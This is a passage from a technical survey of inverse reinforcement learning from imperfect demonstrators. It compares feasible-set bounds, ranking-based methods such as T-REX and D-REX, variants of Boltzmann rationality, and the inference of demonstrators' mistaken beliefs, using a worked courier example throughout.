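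Shrinking the set is useful only if the remaining rewards are close to the truth. Kim and colleagues measure this by the largest loss of the truly optimal policy under any reward left in the set, and they prove two upper limits on that loss. Both limits assume that the declared bounds exclude none of the rewards the observer is trying to recover.

The closeness guarantee applies if some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If the mixture has occupancy d and average bound ε, and the optimal policy has occupancy d*, the optimal policy loses at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where the first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. This holds because the mixture loses at most ε under any reward in the set, and since no reward exceeds 1, moving from the mixture to the optimal policy can lower the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁.

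The coverage guarantee is less obvious, because it allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal. Suppose a courier begins each trip with a detour that wastes exactly 2 minutes and then always takes the short route. If the declared bound is 2 minutes, the detour uses all of it, so the choice of route can't be another mistake and w is at most 50. If the bound is 2.5 minutes, the choice of route could waste another half minute, and w could be as high as 55. The theorem requires enough demonstrators that, under every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's loss would exceed its bound. Each demonstrator can then provide correct information about the part of the task it does well, but only if its bound is close to its actual loss.

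In Proposition 3.9, Kim and colleagues compare this with two estimators that fit a single reward to all the demonstrations. For each estimator, they construct data on which the closeness guarantee is arbitrarily tight, but the estimated reward still makes the optimal policy lose at least some fixed amount.

In the maximum entropy example, one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and many bad ones always take the worse. The bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, so they don't affect the feasible set. The maximum entropy estimator gives each of them a fixed positive β, and with enough of them the worse action gets the higher reward. A fixed positive β implies that a demonstrator is better than random, so this result comes partly from giving a positive β to demonstrators nobody has reason to trust. It doesn't apply to methods that estimate a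 separate β for each demonstrator.

In the ranking example, an optimal demonstrator and two middling ones all rank above a bad one, but the data don't compare the optimal demonstrator with the middling ones. The estimator then puts all the reward on the action that the middling ones favour. The feasible set avoids this error because the optimal demonstrator has a declared bound of zero. Adding the two missing comparisons would also correct the ranking estimator, provided the middling demonstrators take the best action rarely enough. The example therefore shows only that a ranking with missing comparisons can lead to the wrong reward.

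### Two experiments with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one case, the k-th demonstrator knew k portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the other, each knew just one portal. For portals they didn't know, demonstrators followed the best path that ignored portals. Kim and colleagues measured the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

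| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Improving | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The one-portal case is more interesting because no demonstrator came close to optimal, yet the feasible-set method still found a reward under which the optimal policy lost little. But a reward that is equal everywhere would get zero, the best possible score on this measure. The method avoids that reward by choosing the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be worse. A low score is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how well a machine trained on the learned reward would perform. The maximum entropy comparison also used β = 1 for every demonstrator.

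In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The test was how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method's accuracy rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, and averaged 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

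In this comparison, the feasible-set method had extra information. Its baseline was a solution with the placeholder in every call, which is the mistake the demonstrators made. The training objective therefore directly lowered that mistake's score, while the maximum entropy model had to fit data in which most tool calls could be placeholders. The result supports using a known bad baseline at least as much as it supports feasible sets.

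### Where does ε come from?

A loss is measured in units of reward, and the observer doesn't know the reward. Someone who says that the courier loses at most half a minute per trip must already have some idea of how bad a fall is. Poiani and colleagues motivate their work with racing drivers, whose teams know roughly how professionals and amateurs compare. Racing is probably the best case, because lap times measure most of what matters there, while most human behaviour has no equivalent measure.

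Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown, starting with loose values and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. Their experiments used ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether it knew one portal or all 20, so the results provide little evidence about how to choose ε or what a bad choice would do.

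Setting ε too high is safer than setting it too low, which can exclude the true value of w. With ε = 1, the courier's range widens to 0–62.5, which is less informative but still contains the narrower range. If w is really 20, the courier loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes per trip, so setting ε = 0.5 rules out the correct value.

The data may not reveal that the declared bound is wrong. As ε gets smaller, the set shrinks toward w = 50 but never becomes empty, because at 50 the routes tie and nobody loses anything. Kim and colleagues' basic feasible set is never empty either, because it always contains the all-equal reward. The set can become empty, and so show that the bound is wrong, only if the observer has ruled out such rewards in some other way. For the courier with the 2-minute detour, the penalty for a minute is fixed, so a declared bound of 1.5 would leave the set empty.

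Picking a single reward from the set makes the answer depend even more on ε. If the baseline is a courier who chooses routes by coin flip, Kim and colleagues' selection rule maximises (0.8 − 0.5)(5 − 0.1w) and so picks the lowest feasible w. This is 50 − 50ε, as long as w can go that low, which gives 25 for ε = 0.5 and 40 for ε = 0.2. The Boltzmann estimate was 50 − 13.86/β. Each estimate depends on a number, ε or β, that can't be determined from these trips. The advantage of ε is that an observer can report the whole range of feasible w instead of a single value, and that range contains the true w if the bound holds.

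### Learning from rankings

It may be easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to say how good either is. Daniel Brown and colleagues used such judgements in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). If someone ranks trajectory j above trajectory i, T-REX gives that judgement the probability

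P(i ≺ j) = exp(r(j)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))),

where r(j) is the total reward of trajectory j, and then fits the reward that makes all the rankings most probable. It needs no model of how the demonstrator chose its actions. It does need a model of the ranker, and that model is Boltzmann rationality applied to pairs of trajectories.

A reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others may also favor behavior better than any of them. There is no comparable reason to expect methods that copy the demonstrator to outperform it. On simulated running and hopping robots (the HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks), T-REX produced policies significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstrator quality tested.

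Rankings alone often don't determine the size of the reward. If a supervisor ranks a week with nine short trips out of ten above a week with five, the formula gives that judgement odds of exp(4(5 − 0.1w)) to 1. The odds keep rising as w falls, so the best fit is the lowest w allowed. The supervisor could also make systematic mistakes, for example because they see delivery times but not injuries.

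D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces rankings without a supervisor. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs the copy with more and more of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and passes the rankings to T-REX. Brown and colleagues also derived conditions under which a learner can outperform its demonstrator.

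This ranking assumes that noise makes the demonstrator worse. A copy of the courier takes the short route on 80% of trips with no noise, 65% if half its choices are random, and 50% if all are. D-REX ranks these from best to worst in that order and concludes that the short route is better. This is correct if w is 20, but the ranking is backwards if w is 80, because the original courier then loses 2.4 minutes per trip on average and the fully random copy loses only 1.5. Random noise improves a demonstrator who is wrong often enough in the same direction, and this is when a method for learning from poor demonstrations would be most useful.

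*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. It also notes that both methods fit a reward and then train a policy on it, so the policy may reach states that no demonstration covered, where the learned reward can be unreliable. A 2023 method by Sikchi and colleagues instead learns the reward and the policy together, from both preferences and expert demonstrations.

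Kim and colleagues show how to add comparisons to a feasible set if the ranker can also give a minimum difference. Suppose the supervisor says that the week with nine short trips was better than the week with five by at least 0.4 minutes per trip. Then 0.4(5 − 0.1w) ≥ 0.4, so w is at most 40. Combined with the first courier's bound, this puts w between 25 and 40, which excludes the uninformative answer of 50.

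## How can random mistakes be modelled more closely?

When nobody can state a limit on the demonstrator's losses, an observer can still assume that the demonstrator chooses noisily, as maximum entropy models do, but describe the noise better. Researchers have relaxed the standard formula's assumptions that one β fits every person and situation, that all options are distinct and available, and that mistakes at different steps are independent.

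### Demonstrators of different quality

Suppose a second courier serves the same customer and takes the short route on 60% of trips. The log-odds of taking the short route are 1.386 for the first courier and 0.405 for the second. If both have the same w, the first courier's β must be 3.4 times the second's. If both have β = 1, the first acts as though w were 36.1 and the second as though it were 45.9.

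IRLEED, a method that Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allows for both kinds of difference. It gives demonstrator i the policy

Pᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp( βᵢ Q_soft(s, a; θ + δᵢ) ),

where θ contains the weights of the true reward and δᵢ is the error in how demonstrator i perceives that reward. A small δᵢ means an accurate demonstrator, and a large βᵢ means a precise one. The algorithm fits θ and every δᵢ and βᵢ together by maximum likelihood. When it updates θ, it weights each demonstrator by βᵢ, so people who choose consistently have more influence.

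The behaviour depends on θ and δᵢ only through their sum, which makes them hard to separate. With β = 1 for both couriers, a true w of 41 with errors of about −5 and +5 fits their trips as well as a true w of 80 with errors of −43.9 and −34.1. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several best fits, and give no guarantee of recovering it. Their practical version penalises large errors, which would select 41 here. That is sensible if the couriers' errors cancel out, but if both underestimate how bad a fall is, the shared part of their error ends up in the estimate of w. If each β is also free, every w below 50 fits both couriers with no perception errors, so the penalty doesn't favour any of those values.

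In their main test of reward recovery, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators on a grid, with 40 trajectories each, at 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. The policies that IRLEED learned did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, a problem that a separate β for each person would not fix. However, Beliaev and Pedarsani generated the demonstrators from the same formula that IRLEED fits, and drew their perception errors independently around zero. A group of people who all make the same mistake would be a harder test.

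The other experiments measured only performance. In a simulated Moon landing with imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, IRLEED's policy earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for inverse soft-Q learning, the algorithm IRLEED builds on. For the Atari game Qbert, Beliaev and Pedarsani added recordings of human players to games played by a trained program. This raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while inverse soft-Q learning's rose only from 8,092 to 8,182. The human recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and frame rates from the simulated game, so some of the gain may come from handling these differences rather than human error.

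### Noise that depends on the situation

The same person may be reliable on familiar streets and erratic on ice. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state:

P(ζ) ∝ exp( Σ β(s) R(s) ),

where the sum runs over the states in trajectory ζ. Lerner makes β(s) a weighted sum of the state's features, so that it can extend to states nobody has visited.

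This formula multiplies the reward collected in a state by β(s), which is different from making the choice in that state more random. A low β on icy ground describes a courier who gives little weight to what happens there. To describe a courier who gets flustered there and picks a route carelessly, one would instead put β(s) in front of the Q-values in Boltzmann rationality.

It also doesn't separate β(s) from the reward. Lerner notes that the extra parameters are redundant for a single demonstrator and proposes fitting several people who share a reward. This isn't enough for the couriers if lying on the ground after a fall is a state of its own, because doubling w and halving every courier's β in that state leaves all the predictions unchanged. Lerner planned experiments on human play but did not run them. The only result comes from a toy grid, where the method recovered the parameters of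 agents built from its own formula.

### Setting β for each type of feedback

People can also express what they want by comparing two trajectories or stopping a robot, and they may be better at some types of feedback than others. Judging which of two drives was smoother is easier than driving smoothly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) fit a separate β to each type of feedback. They ask the person to act on a reward the experimenter has specified, then choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable.

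For the courier, this could be a computer game in which the courier loses 1 point per minute and 20 per fall. The short route is then better by 3 points. If the courier takes it 95% of the time, β = (ln 19)/3 ≈ 0.98. With this β, the original ten trips give w = 35.9, assuming the courier is as careful on the road as in the game.

In simulations on small grids, Ghosal and colleagues compared a fitted β with the common default of 1. The fitted value led to much better rewards when the simulated person was noisier than the default implied, but made little difference when the person was less noisy. They therefore advise choosing a lower β when in doubt.

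An observer who sets β too high will abandon the true reward after a single mistake, because under that reward a choice that loses Δ compared with the best option has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). If w is 20, a long trip loses 3, so its probability is at most 5% at β = 1 and at most about three in ten million at β = 5.

But the advice doesn't apply to every use of the estimate. Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from five pieces of feedback at a time, where overconfidence is the main danger. The courier from the earlier table has a true β of 1. With data from many of the courier's trips, assuming a β of 2 makes the estimate of w about 7 too high, while assuming 0.5 makes it about 14 too low. If the short route in another pair saved only 3 minutes at the same risk, the low estimate would favour it, although the long route is better by 0.61.

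They also claim that if a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the courier is a counterexample. When all ten trips are short, w = 0 fits better than w = 20 at any positive β.

A fitted β can partly compensate for errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future too steeply, people who attended mostly to the most intense moments, and people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two groups but not for the optimists. The best β for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. Even where fitting β helped, the inferred reward was often much less accurate than when the actual bias was known. With the steepest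 discounting, a Boltzmann model could match the behaviour almost perfectly, but many different rewards explained that behaviour equally well.

They then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which type of feedback to request. In simulation, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if it was equally low for both, because a very noisy demonstrator often does something that reveals little. The study is small, but it is direct evidence that a single default β can be wrong even for the same person on the same task.

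Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one judgement to the next. Their data are comparisons between a language model's answers, not demonstrations. A second language model estimates the probability that a known cognitive bias influenced each comparison, and the method sets β between 0 and 1, lower when that probability is higher. They tested this on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times in four. After training with the varying β, the model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, against 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. The gains exceeded 80 percentage points for types of bias that the second model identified at least 85% of the time, and were at most 1 point for types it identified little better than chance. Lowering β helps only when there is information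 beyond the choices themselves about which ones are mistakes.

### Counting near-duplicates once

Listing the same route several times distorts the Boltzmann estimate, as we saw with the two pavements. Now suppose the short route consists of four near-identical lanes and the long one is a single road. The courier still takes the short route on 80% of trips, split evenly between the lanes. Each lane then gets 20% of trips, the same as the long road, so under plain Boltzmann rationality they are equally good and w = 50 for every positive β.

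Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of similar ones:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ').

The sum runs over all available trajectories ζ', and s measures how close two trajectories are in their features. If the four lanes have identical features, each lane's weight is divided by 4, so together they have the weight of one option. This restores w = 36.1 at β = 1. Options with no close neighbours keep their full weight.

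For trajectories that are similar but not identical, s falls smoothly with distance, at a rate that depends on a bandwidth. If each lane is only half as similar to the others as to itself, the divisor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and w is 40.8. The modeller chooses the features, and an algorithm estimates the bandwidth from a sample of trajectories. The correction therefore depends on the quality of the features, which could miss a difference between two lanes that matters to the courier.

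Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle. One group saw equally long paths to the left and right, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicts that the left share should drop to 23%, while LESS predicts that it should stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left. This is clearly inconsistent with the Boltzmann prediction and consistent with the LESS one, though a sample of 37 is too small to detect a modest effect of the extra paths. The researchers also calculated the LESS prediction by treating the three right-hand paths as complete duplicates, so the result supports grouping similar options but doesn't test how LESS decides which are similar. In simulations where they knew the true reward, LESS also inferred it more accurately than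 the Boltzmann model.

### Options the demonstrator never had

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the choice set, and most IRL methods include every physically possible option in that set. People often have fewer options. Suppose that on eight of the ten mornings the courier's load was too heavy for a hill on the long route. The eight short trips then had probability 1 whatever w was, so they contain no information about it. On the two mornings with a real choice the courier went the long way, which suggests a w above 50. An observer who believes that both routes were open every day will still infer a w of 36.1.

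*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies this problem for people who teach a robot arm by steering it with a joystick. A beginner who wants the arm to carry coffee may be unable to keep the cup upright, so even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot compares that attempt with every motion it could have made, it finds many that spill less and infers that the person wanted to spill.

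Jonnavittula and Losey analyse what happens when an observer gets the choice set wrong, for a person who always picks the best available option and an observer who assumes this. If the assumed set is too large, the observer can become certain of the wrong reward. If it is too small, the worst outcome is that the observer learns nothing, since a person with only one option would take it under any reward. They therefore recommend erring on the small side. Waiting for people to reveal their choice set takes too long, because they rarely demonstrate things they don't want. With two kinds of motion available and β = 5, the chance of seeing the much worse one in 50 demonstrations may be no more than 29%.

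Their algorithm builds a choice set from the demonstrations by adding versions with small random disturbances, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less often. It then looks for a reward under which the real demonstrations score higher than these alternatives. In the coffee demonstration, the person spills less than in the clumsier variants, so the robot infers that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

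Ten students tested this on three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The experimenters made the intended motion impossible to produce, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Bayesian IRL with an unrestricted choice set, and its motions were better. The algorithm also outperformed a version that used only random disturbances. But since every task had such an obstacle, the study doesn't measure how much a small choice set worsens the estimates when the user can produce the intended motion. Someone who deliberately pours out half the coffee could look like someone trying not to spill, if all the clumsier variants of the motion spill more. The method shares this weakness with D-REX, which also assumes that disturbed behaviour is worse.

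*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines a wider range of errors. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts because of its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and small portions.

In simulations on four grids containing lava, they drew random pairs of true and assumed choice sets. The median loss was zero for each type of error, so the wrong set usually did not change what the robot went on to do. The large losses occurred when the person lacked the best option and also had options the robot didn't know about. The loss could then be ten times the maximum found when only one of these conditions held.

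In the courier example, let w be 80 and suppose the long route is closed. The only alternative to the short route is a steep cut-through, which saves one more minute but has a 30% chance of a fall. The courier sensibly takes the short route every time. An observer who knows which routes are available learns only that w is above 5. An observer who wrongly believes the long route was open concludes that w is below 50, and so recommends the short route over the safer long one when it reopens.

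Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors are harmless on average. Suppose each pair of true and assumed sets is as likely to occur as the same pair swapped, and the person would choose the same option from either set. Then every harmful error is matched by an equally likely error that helps by the same amount, so the expected loss is zero. This result doesn't help in a particular domain, where the error will usually go in one direction. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that paths avoiding the goal were also options. This false assumption led to a loss of 0.666 in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

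Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too large a set makes the observer overconfident, but in the random experiments by Freedman and colleagues it tended to make the observer underconfident. The proof assumes every choice has a probability of 0 or 1, so adding an option can only rule out more rewards. With a finite β, an added option can instead be evidence against the reward the other options favoured, which leaves the observer less sure. Jonnavittula and Losey still found overconfidence in simulations with noisy choosers, so whether the observer becomes overconfident or underconfident probably depends on which options it gets wrong. Assuming a small set is therefore not always the cautious choice.

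### Mistakes that persist

If a courier has fallen into the habit of using the worse route, a standard Boltzmann model that knows the reward will go on predicting the better one, no matter how many trips it has to go on. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) ),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Each action is then evidence about which policy the person has, so earlier behaviour helps to predict later behaviour, including in other states.

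This also changes how much an observer can learn about the reward from a record. Suppose the courier takes the short route on all ten trips, and w is either 20 or 80. At β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives odds of e³⁰, or about ten trillion to 1, in favour of 20. If the courier instead picked either "always short" or "always long" at the start, with the same β applied to the return per trip, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, however many trips the observer watches, because every trip follows from that one choice. If β multiplied the total return over the ten trips, the odds would be e³⁰ again.

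There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. They also choose a starting distribution that favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. A second network predicts a person's next action from the actions seen so far.

They tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to copy other human players in the same kitchens, although it used no human data beyond the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. It had the advantage of being given the reward.

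Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train an artificial partner, then paired it with a program trained to imitate human players. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher in every layout than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Giving them a memory of the other player's past actions made little difference, so the improvement did not come from adapting to individual habits during the game.

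Neither test involved recovering a reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward learning, but leave this to future work. Their argument is reasonable, since a model that cannot explain behaviour under the correct reward is unlikely to identify that reward. But the policy distribution predicts well partly because it can attribute repeated behaviour to habit, and the more it does so, the less evidence that behaviour provides about what the person wants.

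### Entropy terms that allow zero probability

The exponential formula gives every action some chance of occurring, however bad it is. This becomes a problem when there are many bad actions. If one action is good and 1,000 others are each worse by 5, the good one has a probability of only 13% at β = 1.

The behaviour comes from the entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model. The first sliver of probability given to an unused action raises −Σ P log P so steeply that it is always worth the loss in reward. Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, is a family of alternatives that includes the usual entropy as a limiting case. One member is ½(1 − Σ P²), for which the gain from that first sliver is limited. For a single decision, the demonstrator then maximises

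Σ P(a) Q(a) + (1/β) × ½(1 − Σ P(a)²),

and the solution is

P(a) = max( β Q(a) − τ, 0 ),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Actions whose Q-values fall too far below the best one get a probability of exactly zero.

For two routes, this gives the short one a probability of ½ + β(5 − 0.1w)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Setting β to 0.5 matches the exponential formula with β = 1 when the routes are nearly equal. The courier's 80% then implies w = 38, close to the earlier 36.1, so the choice of entropy has little effect on the estimate when mistakes are moderate.

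The choice of formula matters a great deal for large mistakes. Under this model, at this β, the courier never takes a route that is worse by 2 or more. A single long trip therefore rules out every w of 30 or less, while the exponential formula would still give that trip a 5% chance if w were 20. If w is 20 and the courier makes the long trip once because of a missed turning, the model rules out the true value, and later data cannot restore it. Adding a small fixed chance of a random choice prevents this, but the observer must then decide how large to make it.

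## What if the demonstrator is mistaken about the world?

Better models of random noise don't help with a courier who thinks the short route is safer than it is. An alternative is to assume that demonstrators act well for the world as they believe it to be. The observer keeps an exponential choice formula but computes the Q-values from the demonstrator's beliefs:

Q̂(s, a) = Ê[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a') ].

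The only change is in the average Ê, which uses the transition probabilities that the demonstrator believes instead of the true ones.

Suppose the courier believes that the short route carries a 2% chance of a fall, when the true chance is 10%. The short route then seems better to the courier by 5 − 0.02w. At β = 1, taking it on 80% of trips still implies a difference of 1.386, so w = 3.614/0.02 = 180.7, five times the earlier estimate of 36.1. At the true 10% risk, this w makes the short route worse by 13.1, so the advice reverses and the courier should never take it.

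### Why choices alone can't separate belief from reward

The courier's choices depend only on the believed chance of a fall multiplied by w. At β = 1 this product is 3.614, and many pairs of values produce it:

| Believed chance of a fall | Inferred w | True advantage of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 36.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 72.3 | −2.2 |
| 2% | 180.7 | −13.1 |

Watching the courier on other routes may not help. If the courier believes the risk on every street is one fifth of its true value and has w = 180.7, they will make the same choices as an accurate courier with w = 36.1 on every pair of routes. We cannot distinguish a proportional error in belief from a smaller w, however many choices we observe.

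Other kinds of error do show up in the courier's choices. Suppose the courier subtracts eight percentage points from every risk. They would then judge an alley with a 30% risk to have a 22% risk, giving an expected loss of 39.8 at w = 180.7. For the accurate courier with w = 36.1, the expected loss is 10.8. If the alley saved 20 minutes, the mistaken courier would usually avoid it and the accurate one would usually take it.

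The observer can detect a proportional error only in a case where the penalty for a fall is known. For example, the courier might steer a delivery cart along the same streets by remote control, losing 1 point per minute and 60 points per fall. At β = 1, the courier would send the cart the short way on 27% of trips if they believed the risk of a fall was 10%, and on 98% if they believed it was 2%. The observer can work out the belief from these choices and then use it to estimate w from the original trips. This assumes that the courier is equally careful in both tasks and thinks the cart is as likely to fall as they are.

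### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this approach into a general method. They call a person's beliefs about the effects of actions the internal dynamics, T̂(s' | s, a). They first estimate T̂, then use it to learn unknown rewards.

The person begins by performing several tasks whose rewards Rᵢ the observer knows. For each task, the program looks for soft Q-values that make the person's actions as probable as possible under the maximum causal entropy policy. These Q-values must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, with the person's beliefs in place of the true dynamics:

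Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s' | s, a) ( Rᵢ(s, a, s') + γ Vᵢ(s') ).

The sum runs over the possible next states s', and Vᵢ is the soft value. Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share the same T̂. Since the rewards are fixed, the program can fit the actions and satisfy the equation only by adjusting T̂. In practice, it enforces the equation approximately, by adding a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the two sides. When there are too many states to check, it applies the penalty to a sample of them.

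A single task isn't enough to identify what the demonstrator believes about the effects of actions. Someone heading for one target might believe that every action leads straight there, and that belief would be consistent with anything they did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also try restricting the beliefs so that the person expects each action to have the true effect of some available action, as if they had mixed up the buttons.

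Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users who were wrong about which button moved them in which direction on a 7 × 7 grid. The method estimated these beliefs accurately when the confusion was the same everywhere, and its estimates improved with more tasks. Learning was much harder when the confusion varied across the grid. The method also recovered the false belief of another simulated user, who steered a moving point as if it had no inertia and so kept overshooting the target.

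They then tried to learn rewards from the users with mixed-up buttons. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed the users knew the true dynamics. It learned rewards that led to good behaviour when it used the users' estimated beliefs instead. A variant of a 2016 algorithm by Herman and colleagues, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

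The human test used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played it on nine tasks, each with a different landing site. Under the estimated beliefs, the game ran more slowly than it really did and had weaker forces, as if players underestimated gravity. To assist the players, a program used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

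These results are consistent with a false belief, but a player who understood the physics perfectly and reacted too slowly might play the same way. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may also know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the true one takes too much thought. They didn't try to infer an unknown reward from human players.

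The estimate from each player's own games matched the one from earlier players' games, which suggests that the players shared the error. IRLEED would attribute such an error to the reward.

The method also assumes that beliefs don't change. This is reasonable for a short game, but less so for the courier. In 100 trips, 80 of them short, the courier would fall about eight times and would probably stop believing that the risk was 2%.

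### Estimating reward and beliefs together

If there are no tasks with known rewards, the observer can try to estimate the reward and the beliefs from the same behaviour. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. Let P be the matrix of believed transition probabilities, R the reward and V the soft value of each state. For any other beliefs P', the reward

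R' = R − γ(P' − P)V

gives the same Q-values and therefore the same behaviour. It works by subtracting from each action's reward whatever the new beliefs add to its expected future value. If the reward can take any form, every possible belief fits, not only beliefs that are wrong by a constant factor.

Wei and colleagues therefore add a prior that favours accurate beliefs:

prior ∝ exp( λ Σ log P̂(s' | s, a) ).

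Here P̂ stands for the believed probabilities, and the sum runs over the transitions in the demonstrations. This prior gives more weight to beliefs under which those transitions were likely. A large λ means the observer expects the demonstrator to know the environment well.

In the courier example, suppose 8 of 80 short trips ended in a fall. The courier's choices fit any believed risk q equally well as long as w = 3.614/q, so only the prior distinguishes between values of q. For any λ above zero, the prior favours the observed rate of 10%, so the best estimate of w is again 36.1. If the courier believes the risk is 2%, the true w is 180.7, but watching more trips will not move the estimate towards it. By using this prior, the observer assumes that the courier is right, and only that assumption makes the answer unique. The size of λ affects the best estimate only if the observer restricts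 the reward enough for behaviour to carry some information about beliefs.

Wei and colleagues' test on a 5 × 5 grid restricted the reward to depend only on the state. With a weak prior for accurate beliefs (λ = 0.001), the algorithm inferred that the demonstrator believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid doesn't allow. It also assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. With stronger priors (λ = 0.5 or 10), it inferred fewer impossible moves and concentrated the reward closer to the goal. But the simulated demonstrator apparently knew the rules of the grid, so the test favoured a prior for accurate beliefs.

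They mainly aimed to train policies that perform well, not to discover the demonstrator's false beliefs. When λ is large, the estimated dynamics are accurate where there are data and pessimistic elsewhere, which discourages the learner from trying actions whose effects it has never seen. Their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of nine benchmark settings with simulated robots. They leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

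The observer can also ask the courier how often short trips end in a fall. If the courier says about 2 in 100, then w is 180.7. This answer may not match the belief that guides the courier's choices, especially for a physical skill such as steering, where people may be unable to say what they expect. The observer can check by telling the courier the true risk and continuing to watch. A courier with w = 180.7 who accepts the correction would almost never take the short route again, while one who already knew the risk would carry on as before.

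### Not knowing the situation

People can understand how actions work and still be wrong about the situation they are in. For example, the courier may know that ice is slippery but not that there is ice in the alley today. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) represents such beliefs as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The person updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation, then chooses actions with probabilities that increase exponentially with their expected value under these beliefs. The observer jointly infers the person's initial beliefs, their preferences and how they discount the future.

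In one example, someone takes a long route that passes a closed noodle shop and ends at a vegetarian cafe. If the person strongly believed that the shop was open, the route suggests that they wanted noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route contains no information about how much they like noodles. The posterior therefore links a strong preference for noodles to a strong belief that the shop was open. The person may also have taken the long route to avoid passing a tempting donut shop.

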